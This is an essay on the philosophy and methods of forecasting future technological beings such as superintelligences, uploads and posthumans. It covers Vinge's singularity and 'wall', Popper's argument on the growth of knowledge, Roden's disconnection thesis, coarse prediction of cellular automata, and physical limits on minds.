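# Predicting future technological beings by extrapolation

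## What is being predicted, and why some call it unknowable

Forecasts about technology usually concern devices, but some concern beings: superintelligences (computer systems whose intellect would greatly exceed the human one in nearly every domain), uploads (human minds copied into computers), and posthumans (descendants of humans, or products of their technology, that are no longer human). These beings do not exist yet, but mathematicians, philosophers, economists and science-fiction writers have been describing them for decades, mostly by extrapolation, which means inferring something about the future from a regularity in past or present cases.

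*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), makes a case for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom started from estimates of the human brain's processing power, estimated how long computer hardware would take to match it, and then considered ways of producing the software. Readers can dispute each step, and at the end of 2033 they can check whether the forecast was right. On his personal website, Bostrom now remarks that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off", without giving a date or grounds. It would be unfair to hold this aside to the standard of a paper, but the contrast raises the question of what would make such a forecast responsible. The answer depends partly on whether anyone can know anything about such beings in advance.

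### Makers that do not exist yet

Someone forecasting the aircraft of the next decade can visit the people who will design them. That may no longer be possible after the first superintelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, told *Wired* in 1995 that people who built machines as smart as humans would soon "make – or cause to be made" smarter ones. The phrase "cause to be made" allows for the earlier machines designing the later ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI that can substitute for human research labour would probably drive very rapid technological development. In both cases, the forecaster must predict the work of minds that are themselves part of the forecast, so a mistake about the first generation carries over to all the later ones.

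The other unknown is what the new beings could do. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than speed. A forecaster can say a fair amount about the weak kind, since it would think human thoughts, only faster. Vinge found it hard to say what the strong kind would be like, so he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. A dog listing human abilities would leave out algebra because it could not conceive of it, not because it had judged algebra unlikely.

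Forecasters face a milder version of this problem when they choose which quantities to plot. Alexander Chislenko, who commented on Vinge's ideas in 1998, observed that people had charted population, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. Each time, they saw all of history as preparation for the current curve, then moved on to another. He expected interest in computing to pass as well, perhaps giving way to indicators of cognitive strength that nobody can quantify. Vinge conceded the pattern but replied that there is an independent reason to watch hardware, because of the plausible link between powerful computation and superhuman intelligence. That seems right, but it leaves open which of the new beings' abilities the hardware curve would measure.

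### Vinge's wall

Vinge first published his doubt about prediction in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He calls it his first "fling" at the subject in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings. In a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He said history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and that this prospect already made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible.

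Vinge gave his reasoning in a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Animals, he argued, adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" cases in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. These minds would also build still more intelligent ones, on ever shorter timescales, and people would have to discard their old models. Vinge saw a symptom of this in his own field, science fiction. Its writers had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now they felt that "an opaque wall across the future" was near.

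The argument gives better support for a large change than for a limit on what can be predicted. The writers' difficulty is evidence of what some well-informed people found hard to imagine around 1990. The comparison with animals is itself an extrapolation from the evolutionary past, where a jump in the power to simulate was followed by a new regime, to a case that nobody has observed. Vinge acknowledged that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event.

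The best known of those analogies compares humans trying to understand posthumans to a goldfish trying to understand human civilisation. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* attributes it to the 1993 essay, which mentions rabbits, robins, chimpanzees and the dog, but no goldfish. The comparison was in circulation by 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson attributed it to Vinge and objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, which people can. Vinge replied to the objection without denying that the comparison was his. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) uses a flatworm instead, saying that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to humans as opera is to a flatworm.

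### Vinge's date

In the same 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a deadline of "within thirty years" can keep moving later. He based his estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

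Vinge reports that participants at an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, disagreed about how much more powerful computers had to become to match the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, which gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own range. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while Vinge inferred from another minority's view of single neurons that the gap might be as large as ten. These figures differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, they put parity about 46 years apart, yet Vinge's forecast range is only 25 years wide. Software also had to be developed, and Vinge expected that to be tricky, with many false starts. He wrote that if the forecast failed, hardware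 performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work that further improvement required.

Vinge reached his date by extrapolation, but his wall implies that extrapolation doesn't work. The two are formally consistent, because the trend runs up to the event and the wall begins behind it. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who had also commented in 1998, pointed out that they conflict when someone extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to say something about 2099. Doing so contradicts the strong claim that nobody can see beyond that arrival. Vinge did not do this with hardware, but he cannot have taken "unknowable" literally, because he described what lay beyond the wall. Progress would be faster there, minds would communicate at variable bandwidths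 and would copy and merge pieces of themselves, and the human race might become physically extinct.

### The claims inside the word "singularity"

Hanson tried to clarify the claim in 1998 by inviting 34 people to comment on it, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied to each, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list from 6 to 20 September.

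In his comment, Bostrom wrote that "singularity" had come to stand for at least three distinct things, which he called Verticality (change so fast that the curve of progress looks almost vertical), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but it was unclear which belonged to the definition. If Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability failed, it would be unclear whether no singularity had occurred or whether one had occurred that Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom thought this question was purely verbal but still worth settling, so that people would stop talking past one another.

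Other comments in the collection make some of these claims without the others. The philosopher Max More expected superintelligence at some point but denied Verticality. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity" because he thought superintelligent machines would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Chislenko asserted Unpredictability without Superintelligence. He argued that nobody had a relevant model of how technology and society interact, and that most people had already reached the point beyond which they could foresee nothing.

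Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even assuming both Verticality and Superintelligence. He noticed that it is a strong claim, because it means that people know little about the world after the singularity and cannot come to know more. Someone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since no present action would have foreseeable effects after the singularity. This does not refute the claim. Vinge accepted much of the consequence in 2007, when he wrote that long-term thinking was almost by definition impractical in a singularity future.

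Anders Sandberg, who studied future technologies, drew a different division. The writer Damien Broderick presented it in his comment for the 1998 symposium; Sandberg's own comment was mainly about how technology spreads. Sandberg distinguished the Transcension, the Inflexion Point, and the Prediction Horizon, or Wall. In the Transcension, people change by augmentation or uploading into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is where an S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to flatten. The Prediction Horizon is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. Broderick added that the Prediction Horizon looks like the Transcension only because of human ignorance.

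This division is more useful to a forecaster because it shows what each claim is about. The Transcension is a claim about the beings, the Inflexion Point about a curve, and the Prediction Horizon about an observer. A horizon moves with the observer, so someone who learns more may see further. Chislenko preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon" for roughly this reason. Vinge agreed that the horizon was part of what he had wanted the word "singularity" to convey. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, and he denied that anything had to become infinite. This is much milder than his 1983 comparison to the centre of a black hole. The Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, explains that centre with Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and the ability to predict would break down there.

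When the commentators pressed him, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and progress would then take forms "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. On 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity*, an email to the list, that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge for some reason still liked the word. Nine days later, in a second email headed *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) passed on a summary in which Vinge repeated the two points and stressed that they left the form of the post-human environment entirely open. Vinge never quite gave up the strong version of his claim, writing that his intuition still favoured it but that he had no killer argument. Later philosophical work can do without the strong version. *Against the singularity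 hypothesis* builds the hypothesis from a quantity, the accelerated growth of that quantity and a resulting discontinuity in human history, and does not include unpredictability.

### Unknown, unpredictable, incomprehensible

A "less understandable" future can still be partly predicted, but how much depends on what counts as a prediction. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable. Few predictions are as close to certain as tomorrow's sunrise. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. Nielsen called an event predictable if people do not assign equal probabilities to the different possible futures. By that definition, ruling out even one possibility counts as prediction. He found it ridiculous to claim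 that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, even if those predictions were much less reliable.

Nielsen's definition has a gap, because equal probabilities depend on how someone lists the possible futures. If the list is "superintelligence by 2040, superintelligence after 2040, never", a person with no information who gives each outcome a third puts the chance of superintelligence ever arriving at two thirds. If the list is "ever" and "never", the same person puts it at one half. Until the forecaster fixes the list, nobody can say whether the probabilities express knowledge. The definition also counts a shift from 50:50 to 51:49 as a prediction, though such a small shift would provide little basis for policy.

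Still, the definition helps to separate conditions that people lump together as "unknowable". A fact is *unknown* when nobody has found it out, and work can change that. Nielsen's example is the 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only elementary facts known since the 1920s, so physicists could have discovered this limit on every future machine about half a century earlier. An event is *unpredictable* for an observer when nothing the observer could learn beforehand would justify treating one outcome as more likely than another. The throw of a fair die comes close to this, even though we understand how dice work. Nielsen made the same distinction when he remarked that understanding does not necessarily imply predictability.

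A thing is *incomprehensible* when the observer could not grasp it even with full access to it. Bostrom imagined a future whose rulers had arranged matter to hold as much pleasure as possible. Present-day humans might have no idea what such pleasure felt like, yet might still predict many aspects of how that future's inhabitants think and act. Finney (1998), in the email discussion, made the same point with ants, which can predict some of what humans do. Strongly superhuman minds may well be incomprehensible, but it does not follow that they are unpredictable. The goldfish and flatworm comparisons persuade largely because listeners infer the second from the first.

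### What an extrapolation can rest on

To judge some futures that contain such beings more likely than others, a forecaster needs a regularity, such as a trend, a theory or a limit, that holds in unobserved cases as well as observed ones.

A trend is a measured quantity that has followed a steady course, like Vinge's hardware curve. Whoever extends it assumes that the causes behind it will go on acting as before. Sandberg (2013), in *Models of Technological Singularity*, describes a case where this went wrong. Several authors fitted world population to the curve

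N(t) = C / (T − t),

where N is the population in year t, C is a constant and T is the year in which the denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published such a fit in 1960 and put their T into the title: Friday, 13 November 2026. Since 1970 the actual population has not followed the curve.

Sandberg does not dismiss such models. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain mathematical singularities, which mark the limits of where those theories apply. In a growth model, a singularity probably means that growth will change to another kind or that factors the modeller left out will come into play. A model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on how it behaves near T. But Sandberg also thinks that data on the rate of change probably cannot support or refute models of a prediction horizon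 or of an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which machines build ever better machines).

A theory states what causes what, so a forecaster can apply it to cases beyond those that suggested it. Bostrom did this when he expected that competing agents after a singularity would be partly predictable from considerations of economic rationality. The risk is that economists developed the theory by studying humans and their firms, and it may not hold for other agents. A forecaster can also use limits, which rule out possibilities. If special relativity is correct, no machine will send signals faster than light, however intelligent it is and whoever builds it. Using limits requires the least knowledge about the beings themselves, but a forecaster learns little from them about what those beings will do.

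Most forecasts mix these bases. Bostrom's 1997 forecast combines a hardware trend with the theory that hardware as powerful as the brain would, with suitable software, be enough for intelligence. If the forecast fails, a critic will want to know whether the trend or the theory was wrong.

### A working sense of "responsible"

A responsible forecaster states the claim, the regularity it rests on, and its likely error. The forecaster also words the claim so that events could show it to be wrong, and considers how people will use it when publishing it.

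Vinge's date does fairly well by this standard. He named his basis, gave a range and described the signs of failure, and by 2007 he was also urging planners to keep alternative outcomes in view. But he attached no probability to the range, and "I'll be surprised" could mean a one-in-ten chance of falling outside it or one in three. He also gave no test for "greater than human intelligence", so two reasonable people could disagree in January 2031 about whether he had been right. His 2007 wording, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", would settle more of those disputes, though it is also a stricter claim.

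The claim that a wall hides the future is hard to test usefully, because a successful prediction about the far side would count against it only after the event, when the knowledge has lost most of its use. Hanson complained in 1998 that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many people who would otherwise have thought seriously about what comes afterwards, and that some of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried. Sandberg had already compared this use of the word to believers ending a discussion by invoking the will of God. When Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers, Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that if the change came slowly it would be "a matter of life and death" that people engaged in it.

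## Removing from the question what cannot be known in advance

Some questions about future beings can't be answered yet because they require knowledge that nobody has produced. A forecaster who spots them early can drop or reword them before collecting data. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the whole future course of human history can't be predicted for this reason. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, has argued something similar about posthumans. Both arguments rule out less than they first seem to, but a forecaster needs to know what each one rules out.

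### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Popper's target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to foretell human development from laws, patterns or trends in past history. He counted Marx, Hegel and Oswald Spengler among the historicists. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from Popper's own preface, where it has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
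2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicists are pursuing a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

Few people will dispute that knowledge influences history. McDonough gives the example of antibiotics, whose discovery had massive effects that nobody could have foreseen. The argument depends mainly on the premise that we cannot predict future knowledge. Popper found this premise convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted from the preface by naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*). An article in Mises Wire explains that such a prediction would be contradictory, because anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge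 would already have it.

Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. He said he had worked one out elsewhere, and he published it in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The premise does not depend on Popper's indeterminism, his view that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, although McDonough traces it to that view. Even a deterministic computer running a fixed program cannot print the result of a long calculation before finding it.

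Popper's proof concerns a predictor's own results, whereas AI systems might make the discoveries that lead to posthumans. A human forecaster still could not predict those discoveries, because stating what a more capable researcher will find requires finding it first. Vinge's principle, that one cannot predict exactly what an agent more intelligent than oneself will do, supports the same conclusion.

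Popper wrote that his argument for the unpredictability of history refutes only the prediction of developments so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them, so it does not show that every part of history is unpredictable. Demographers can forecast the number of seventy-year-olds in 2050 fairly well because those people are already in their mid-forties, although a medical discovery could upset the figure. By contrast, most of what distinguishes a being built by methods not yet discovered will come from new knowledge, so Popper's argument applies more strongly to predictions about such a being than to most predictions about human societies.

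McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the limited resources and growing population of his day. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births. He was still right that people starve if population outgrows the food supply for long enough. His mistake was to assume that nobody would find a way to prevent such a shortage.

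A forecaster may also add to the knowledge on which the outcome depends. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where capitalism was weak, and change their practices to avoid the revolution he had predicted. Similarly, predicting that a new kind of mind will ignore human interests may prompt its designers to build it differently.

### Predictions with an "if" in them

Popper thought that some social prediction was possible. His preface exempts predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, such as those that economists make when they test a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains at more length the underlying distinction between conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") and unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Most predictions in natural science are conditional, though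 the best known, such as those of eclipses, are not.

Astronomers predict the date of an eclipse by combining the laws of motion with the current positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. Popper held that this method works over long periods only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system is one, because vast empty space separates it from other systems. Human society changes rapidly and does not repeat itself. The first posthuman would also, by definition, have no precedent, so no one can predict its date the way astronomers predict the date of an eclipse.

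Popper also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A law holds universally, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He concluded that trends cannot support even conditional predictions. This seems too strict, because a forecaster can often name the conditions and include them in the prediction. "Computers will match the brain's processing power by a certain year" is a prophecy, but adding "if chip makers go on improving their products at the present rate" makes it conditional. Readers can then ask how likely the condition is. Vinge's fallback position of 1998 was also conditional, calling superhuman intelligence plausible if technical progress continued.

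Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* applies Popper's criticism to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted the singularity from what he takes to be exponential laws of progress. Perone objects to people presenting such predictions as science, though he does not object to the predictions themselves or deny that they matter. His complaint is fair against anyone who treats a run of exponential growth as a law of history. A forecaster who offers the same prediction as a personal judgement, with its conditions and a probability, does not claim to predict history scientifically, which Popper held to be impossible.

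However, conditions can make forecasts harder to test. Almost any forecast can avoid being proved wrong if it includes the condition "if nothing unexpected happens". And when a forecast says "if X, then Y" and X never happens, nobody learns whether the forecaster understood the connection between them. A useful condition is one that an outsider could check and that has a fair chance of being met.

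### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed Popper's premise about knowledge into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that the invention is no longer in the future, because describing the wheel amounted to inventing it. MacIntyre argues that nobody can predict a radically new concept in detail, because the forecaster would already need to have the concept.

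The story is persuasive because describing a wheel is most of what it takes to invent one. Many inventions can be described long before anyone can build them. People had the concept of a flying machine for centuries before 1903, and they could predict that someone would build one even though they didn't know how. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could similarly have predicted that people would find a much easier way to move heavy loads. That prediction describes what the invention will do but not how it will work, and an observer who had watched people improve their tools might have had grounds for it.

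The usual definition of superintelligence covers only performance, so people can understand a prediction of it, and recognise when it has come true, without knowing the design. But a description of what a device would do is not evidence that anyone can build it. For example, the description "a machine that runs for ever without fuel" is clear, but the laws of thermodynamics rule out such a machine. The forecaster still has to give reasons to think that the device is possible and that someone will succeed in building it.

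Sometimes such reasons are very good. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to have the sequence of human DNA by 2005, and the project announced in 2003 that it was complete. By Popper's argument, the planners could not have known the sequence in advance, but they knew what kind of thing they would learn, had a method that already worked on short stretches of DNA, and could estimate how fast it would become cheaper. A forecaster of posthumans has much less to go on, because there is no method of making them that already works on a small scale.

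### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden thinks the difficulty begins with what a posthuman is. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) describes a system called the Wide Human, which consists of biological humans and the languages, cities, machines and institutions that depend on them and that they depend on. Mobile phones, toothbrushes and domesticated animals belong to it. A "wide descendant" is anything that a part of this system, or an earlier wide descendant, produces through a technical process. It could be a genetically altered child, an upload, or a program written by another program.

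Roden defines a posthuman as a wide descendant that has stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of technical changes, or a wide descendant of such a being. A wide descendant stops belonging only if it can function and replicate outside the human network. No AI system could do this in 2013, because humans had to build and maintain AI systems, and the systems ran on power from other human artefacts. Roden calls the separation a disconnection and compares it to a new species budding off from an old one.

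A forecaster could infer more about posthumans from other definitions. Bostrom, whom Roden quotes, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as cognition or healthy lifespan, that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. Anyone who accepts this definition knows in advance that every posthuman has such a capacity. Roden rejects it as too narrow, because a posthuman might lose some human capacities while gaining others. He imagines beings who share a rich but non-linguistic form of thinking and so no longer need language. In time, they might lose the ability to hold a belief that a sentence can express. Another of his examples is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective with great powers whose individual members can hardly reflect or act for themselves.

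Under Roden's definition, posthumans need not share any inner property that we know of. He uses this to support the view that we have no substantive information about them, and he repeats in Roden (2018), *Disconnection at the Limit*, that the thesis provides none. But this proves less than it appears to, because evidence from outside the definition may fill in what the definition leaves open. If we define a neighbour as whoever lives next door, the definition doesn't mention hearts or kidneys, but we can still be confident that the next neighbour will have both.

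A forecaster can also infer a little from the definition about what posthumans could do, though nothing yet about what they would want. A being that functions and replicates outside the human network must be able to obtain energy and materials and repair itself, or belong to a group that can. Roden similarly concludes that beings with less than human capacities are unlikely to disconnect.

### Prototypes and emergence

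Roden argues that even forecasters who accept the definition do not know which technologies could cause a disconnection. If a technology is conceivable and breaks no physical law, he says, the only sure way to show that it is feasible is to build a working model or prototype. His example is controlled nuclear fusion outside a star. Until the relevant technologies have developed, nobody has reliable grounds for believing that any conceivable route to posthumans is feasible. Once somebody has built such a prototype, the disconnection may be about to start.

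The argument here slips from "sure" to "reliable". In August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having test-fired the design. The physicists at Los Alamos had reliable grounds for expecting it to work, from theory and measurements of the materials. They had a detailed account of the mechanism, which a forecaster of posthumans lacks. Someone might work out parts of such an account for an upload or a synthetic organism before one is built, but nobody has even a sketch of how some other medium of thought would replace language. Roden's requirement of a prototype is therefore too strong as a general rule, but nearly right for the stranger routes he has in mind.

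Roden then borrows a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property is diachronically emergent if it results from a process that takes time and cannot be inferred from the process's initial state. It can be discovered only by letting the process run. Roden thinks it plausible that any disconnection would be diachronically emergent, however it came about. If so, nobody could predict its morally important characteristics and effects beforehand, and people would have a duty to judge posthumans before making them but no way to do so. *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an abstract of the same argument, allows one exception. A simulation might reveal the outcome, but it would have to be so powerful that it could set off a singularity itself.

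Roden points out that the syntax of modern programming languages goes back to nineteenth-century work on formal languages by George Boole and Gottlob Frege. He argues that no forecaster of the time could have predicted the global impact of such rarefied research, and that we have no reason to think ourselves better placed. The example makes it credible that people will overlook some of the research that matters most. It is weaker evidence for emergence. The Victorians lacked most of the description of their starting state, so their failure to predict the computer industry does not show that it couldn't have been derived from a complete description.

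The main gap in Roden's case is that he moves from our ignorance of the routes to posthumanity to the claim that the outcome would be emergent. These are different obstacles. Research can reduce ignorance of the starting point, but if the outcome is emergent in Humphreys' sense, even someone with complete knowledge of the starting point would have to watch the process unfold. Roden gives good reasons to believe that we are ignorant, but his support for emergence is mostly an analogy with other complex processes. He states his conclusion about moral features conditionally, as what follows *if* disconnections are emergent.

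The obstacle would also be temporary. Once an emergent event has occurred, observers can predict further events of the same type from the causes that preceded the first one. On Roden's view, nobody would foresee the first disconnection, but observers might foresee later ones of the same kind.

### Coarse predictions of emergent processes

Even if Roden is right about emergence, emergence may prevent only detailed predictions. A chemist cannot calculate the path of each molecule in a heated flask, but can predict the pressure. Systems in which detailed prediction is as hard as possible can help show how far this holds elsewhere.

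Cellular automata are simple systems of this sort. The most basic consist of a row of cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some produce patterns that look random. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if it allows no shortcut, so that finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running all of them. This is close to Roden's idea that one must let a process run its course.

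In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells of cellular automata into blocks, recorded only some feature of each block, and looked for a new rule that governed the blocks alone. Running the original automaton for several steps and then summarising had to give exactly the same result as summarising first and then running the new rule. They found such rules for automata in every class of Wolfram's classification, from the orderly to the seemingly random. At least one of these automata was irreducible and could carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

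Rule 146 illustrates how this is possible. A cell will be on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on now, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. From a random start, the rule produces an irregular mess. But we can divide the row into blocks of three and ask only whether each block is full, meaning that all its cells are on. Working through the cases shows that three adjacent cells can all be on only if those three and the cell on either side were on one step earlier. Three steps earlier, nine adjacent cells must have been on. So a block is full after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full before. A stretch of 21 full blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps and is gone by step 33, whatever the cells around it do.

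A process that is unpredictable in detail may still be predictable at some other level of description. This refutes the broadest reading of Roden's argument, on which emergence would make everything about posthumans impossible to predict.

The result is much less helpful for predicting posthumans. Israeli and Goldenfeld derived the coarse rule from a detailed rule they knew exactly, but nobody knows the rules by which a disconnection would unfold. A coarse description can also leave out most of what is interesting. Once the last full block has disappeared in automaton 146, the block rule predicts only that no block will ever be full again, although the cells go on producing their irregular pattern.

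The details may matter most for moral questions. Suppose a forecaster could establish that the first posthumans would be numerous and would use a great deal of energy. They might still be either devoted to human welfare or indifferent to it, and the difference might depend on a small choice by the people who built them. Roden claims that both the morally important characteristics and the effects of a disconnection would be unpredictable. He may well be right about the characteristics, such as what posthumans care about, but his claim is too sweeping about the effects, since a coarse forecast might cover heavy competition for energy, which would matter morally.

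### Understanding posthumans after they arrive

In the 2013 paper, Roden sees no grounds for calling any posthuman uninterpretable in principle. He argues that an utterly incomprehensible being would have to lie beyond a fixed limit of understanding that was part of the essence of being human, and he rejects essences of that sort. People's abilities depend partly on their tools, and the technology that created posthumans might also create go-betweens able to think both in sentences and in the new medium. "Posthuman Studies" could then become an ordinary field of research.

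Roden concedes only that some posthumans might think so powerfully, or in so strange a format, that no human could interpret them without undergoing similar changes. In the paper's abstract, he writes that alien posthumans would be interpretable in principle, but "not necessarily by us". This limit is like a dog's inability to learn algebra, which can be explained by an ordinary limit of its brain without supposing that dogs have an essence.

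By 2018 Roden had found a case that strains the concession further. He calls an agent hyperplastic if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own body or structure without losing the ability to make more. If mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other, a hyperplastic agent could never work out what it would believe or want after altering itself. The concepts of belief and desire would then be useless to it, and humans could not use them to understand it either. Roden presents hyperplasticity as an ideal limit that may be impossible in worlds like ours. He uses it to warn that our notion of an agent may not apply to beings very unlike us. In the same paper, he doubts that anyone has principled criteria for recognising a disconnection when it occurs.

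Posthumans might be understandable once they exist, but this possibility is of limited use for forecasting because the evidence would arrive only when they do. It is still a reason not to dismiss the questions that have no answer now, since some of them could be answered then.

### Rewriting "What will posthumans value?"

As it stands, this question cannot be answered, even with more data. It treats posthumans as a single group, though Roden's definition covers beings with very different origins, and it gives no date. "Value" could refer to the goals a being pursues, the experiences it enjoys, or the principles it would defend. A forecaster can get further by breaking the question into parts.

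| Narrower question | Status | Answer, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does being posthuman, in Roden's sense, determine what a being values? | Answerable | No. The definition requires independence from the human system and leaves values open. |
| What must posthumans be able to do, whatever they value? | Answerable | Function and replicate outside the human system, alone or as a group. |
| If the first posthumans are accurate copies of human minds, what will they value at first? | Conditional | Roughly what the people whose minds they copy valued at the time. |
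| If posthumans copy themselves and compete for scarce resources over many generations, which goals will spread? | Conditional | Goals that lead their holders to make more lasting copies, provided that copies inherit them. |
| What will posthumans pursue if their design depends on discoveries that nobody has made? | Not answerable now | The discoveries. |
| Which values will they have that no human has a concept for? | Not answerable now | The concepts, as in MacIntyre's story. |
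| What will it be like to enjoy the things they enjoy? | Not answerable now | Experience of such a life, or contact with someone who has it. |

The second row covers only abilities. A bacterium maintains itself and reproduces without valuing either in any ordinary sense, so a forecaster cannot conclude from these abilities that every posthuman will care about its own survival.

The conditional answers come from theories that may be wrong. An upload might be accurate enough to talk like the original and still have different motivations, and it might soon edit itself, so the question about copies includes the words "at first". The answer about competition comes from the theory of natural selection and does not depend on what the beings are made of. It requires copying, inheritance and scarcity, so it would not apply to a single posthuman that never reproduced and had no rivals.

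On the last row, Roden's book *Posthuman Life* reminded a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat. The comparison is good, but zoologists can still predict where a bat will hunt because they have watched bats, and nobody can yet watch posthumans.

Some people will still want a single figure, for instance the probability that the first posthumans will care about living humans. Call this outcome V. The forecaster can list routes by which the first posthumans might arise, making sure that no two overlap, and add up the contributions:

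P(V) = P(V | uploads) × P(uploads) + P(V | trained AI) × P(trained AI) + P(V | other) × P(other)

Here P(V | uploads) means the probability of V if the first posthumans are uploads, and "other" covers every remaining route, including those that nobody has thought of. In an invented example, uploads have a probability of 0.2 and would care about humans with probability 0.9. AI systems trained to care about humans have a probability of 0.3, and the training would work and last with probability 0.6. Each route contributes 0.18 to P(V), for a total of 0.36. The two routes leave a probability of 0.5 for "other", where the forecaster has no basis for an estimate and can say only that P(V | other) is between 0 and 1. P(V) is therefore between 0.36 and 0.86.

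The width of that range, 0.5, equals the total probability of the routes the forecaster knows nothing about. Better research on uploads could move the range up or down, but it would narrow only if the forecaster learned more about the other routes or found reasons to think them less likely.

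## Starting from physical and computational limits

A forecaster who does not know how the first posthumans will arise can still predict something about them, because any being made of matter and energy is subject to the laws of physics. Conservation of energy, for example, applies to uploads, trained AI systems and beings nobody has thought of, whatever their goals or intelligence. But such a prediction is reliable only if the law is correct and covers the case. Some well-known mistakes came from applying a correct law outside its scope.

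### Limits on any mind

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Nielsen discussed the idea that new technology will make possible everything that physics allows, so there is no point in trying to predict anything. He replied that even if this is true, people do not know very well what physics allows, and they can work on finding out now.

One of Nielsen's examples was faster-than-light signalling. Under special relativity, anyone who could send such signals could also send messages into the past. There is no evidence that this is possible, so he thought it very likely that no AI will ever do it. In a paper on "Jupiter brains", computers as large as planets, Sandberg points out that because signals cannot outrun light, the faster a mind thinks, the longer its internal delays seem to it. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the Earth's diameter. An Earth-sized mind that thought a million times faster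 than a human would experience that delay as nearly twelve hours, so its distant parts could not work together from moment to moment as the parts of a brain do.

The speed of light constrains smaller minds much less than larger ones. In a mailing-list message titled *Constraints on the Singularity*, John K. Clark (1997) called it "not very constraining" because the fastest signals in a brain move at about 100 metres a second. Light is three million times faster, so a brain-sized device could run up to three million times faster than a brain before signal delays limited it more than they limit us.

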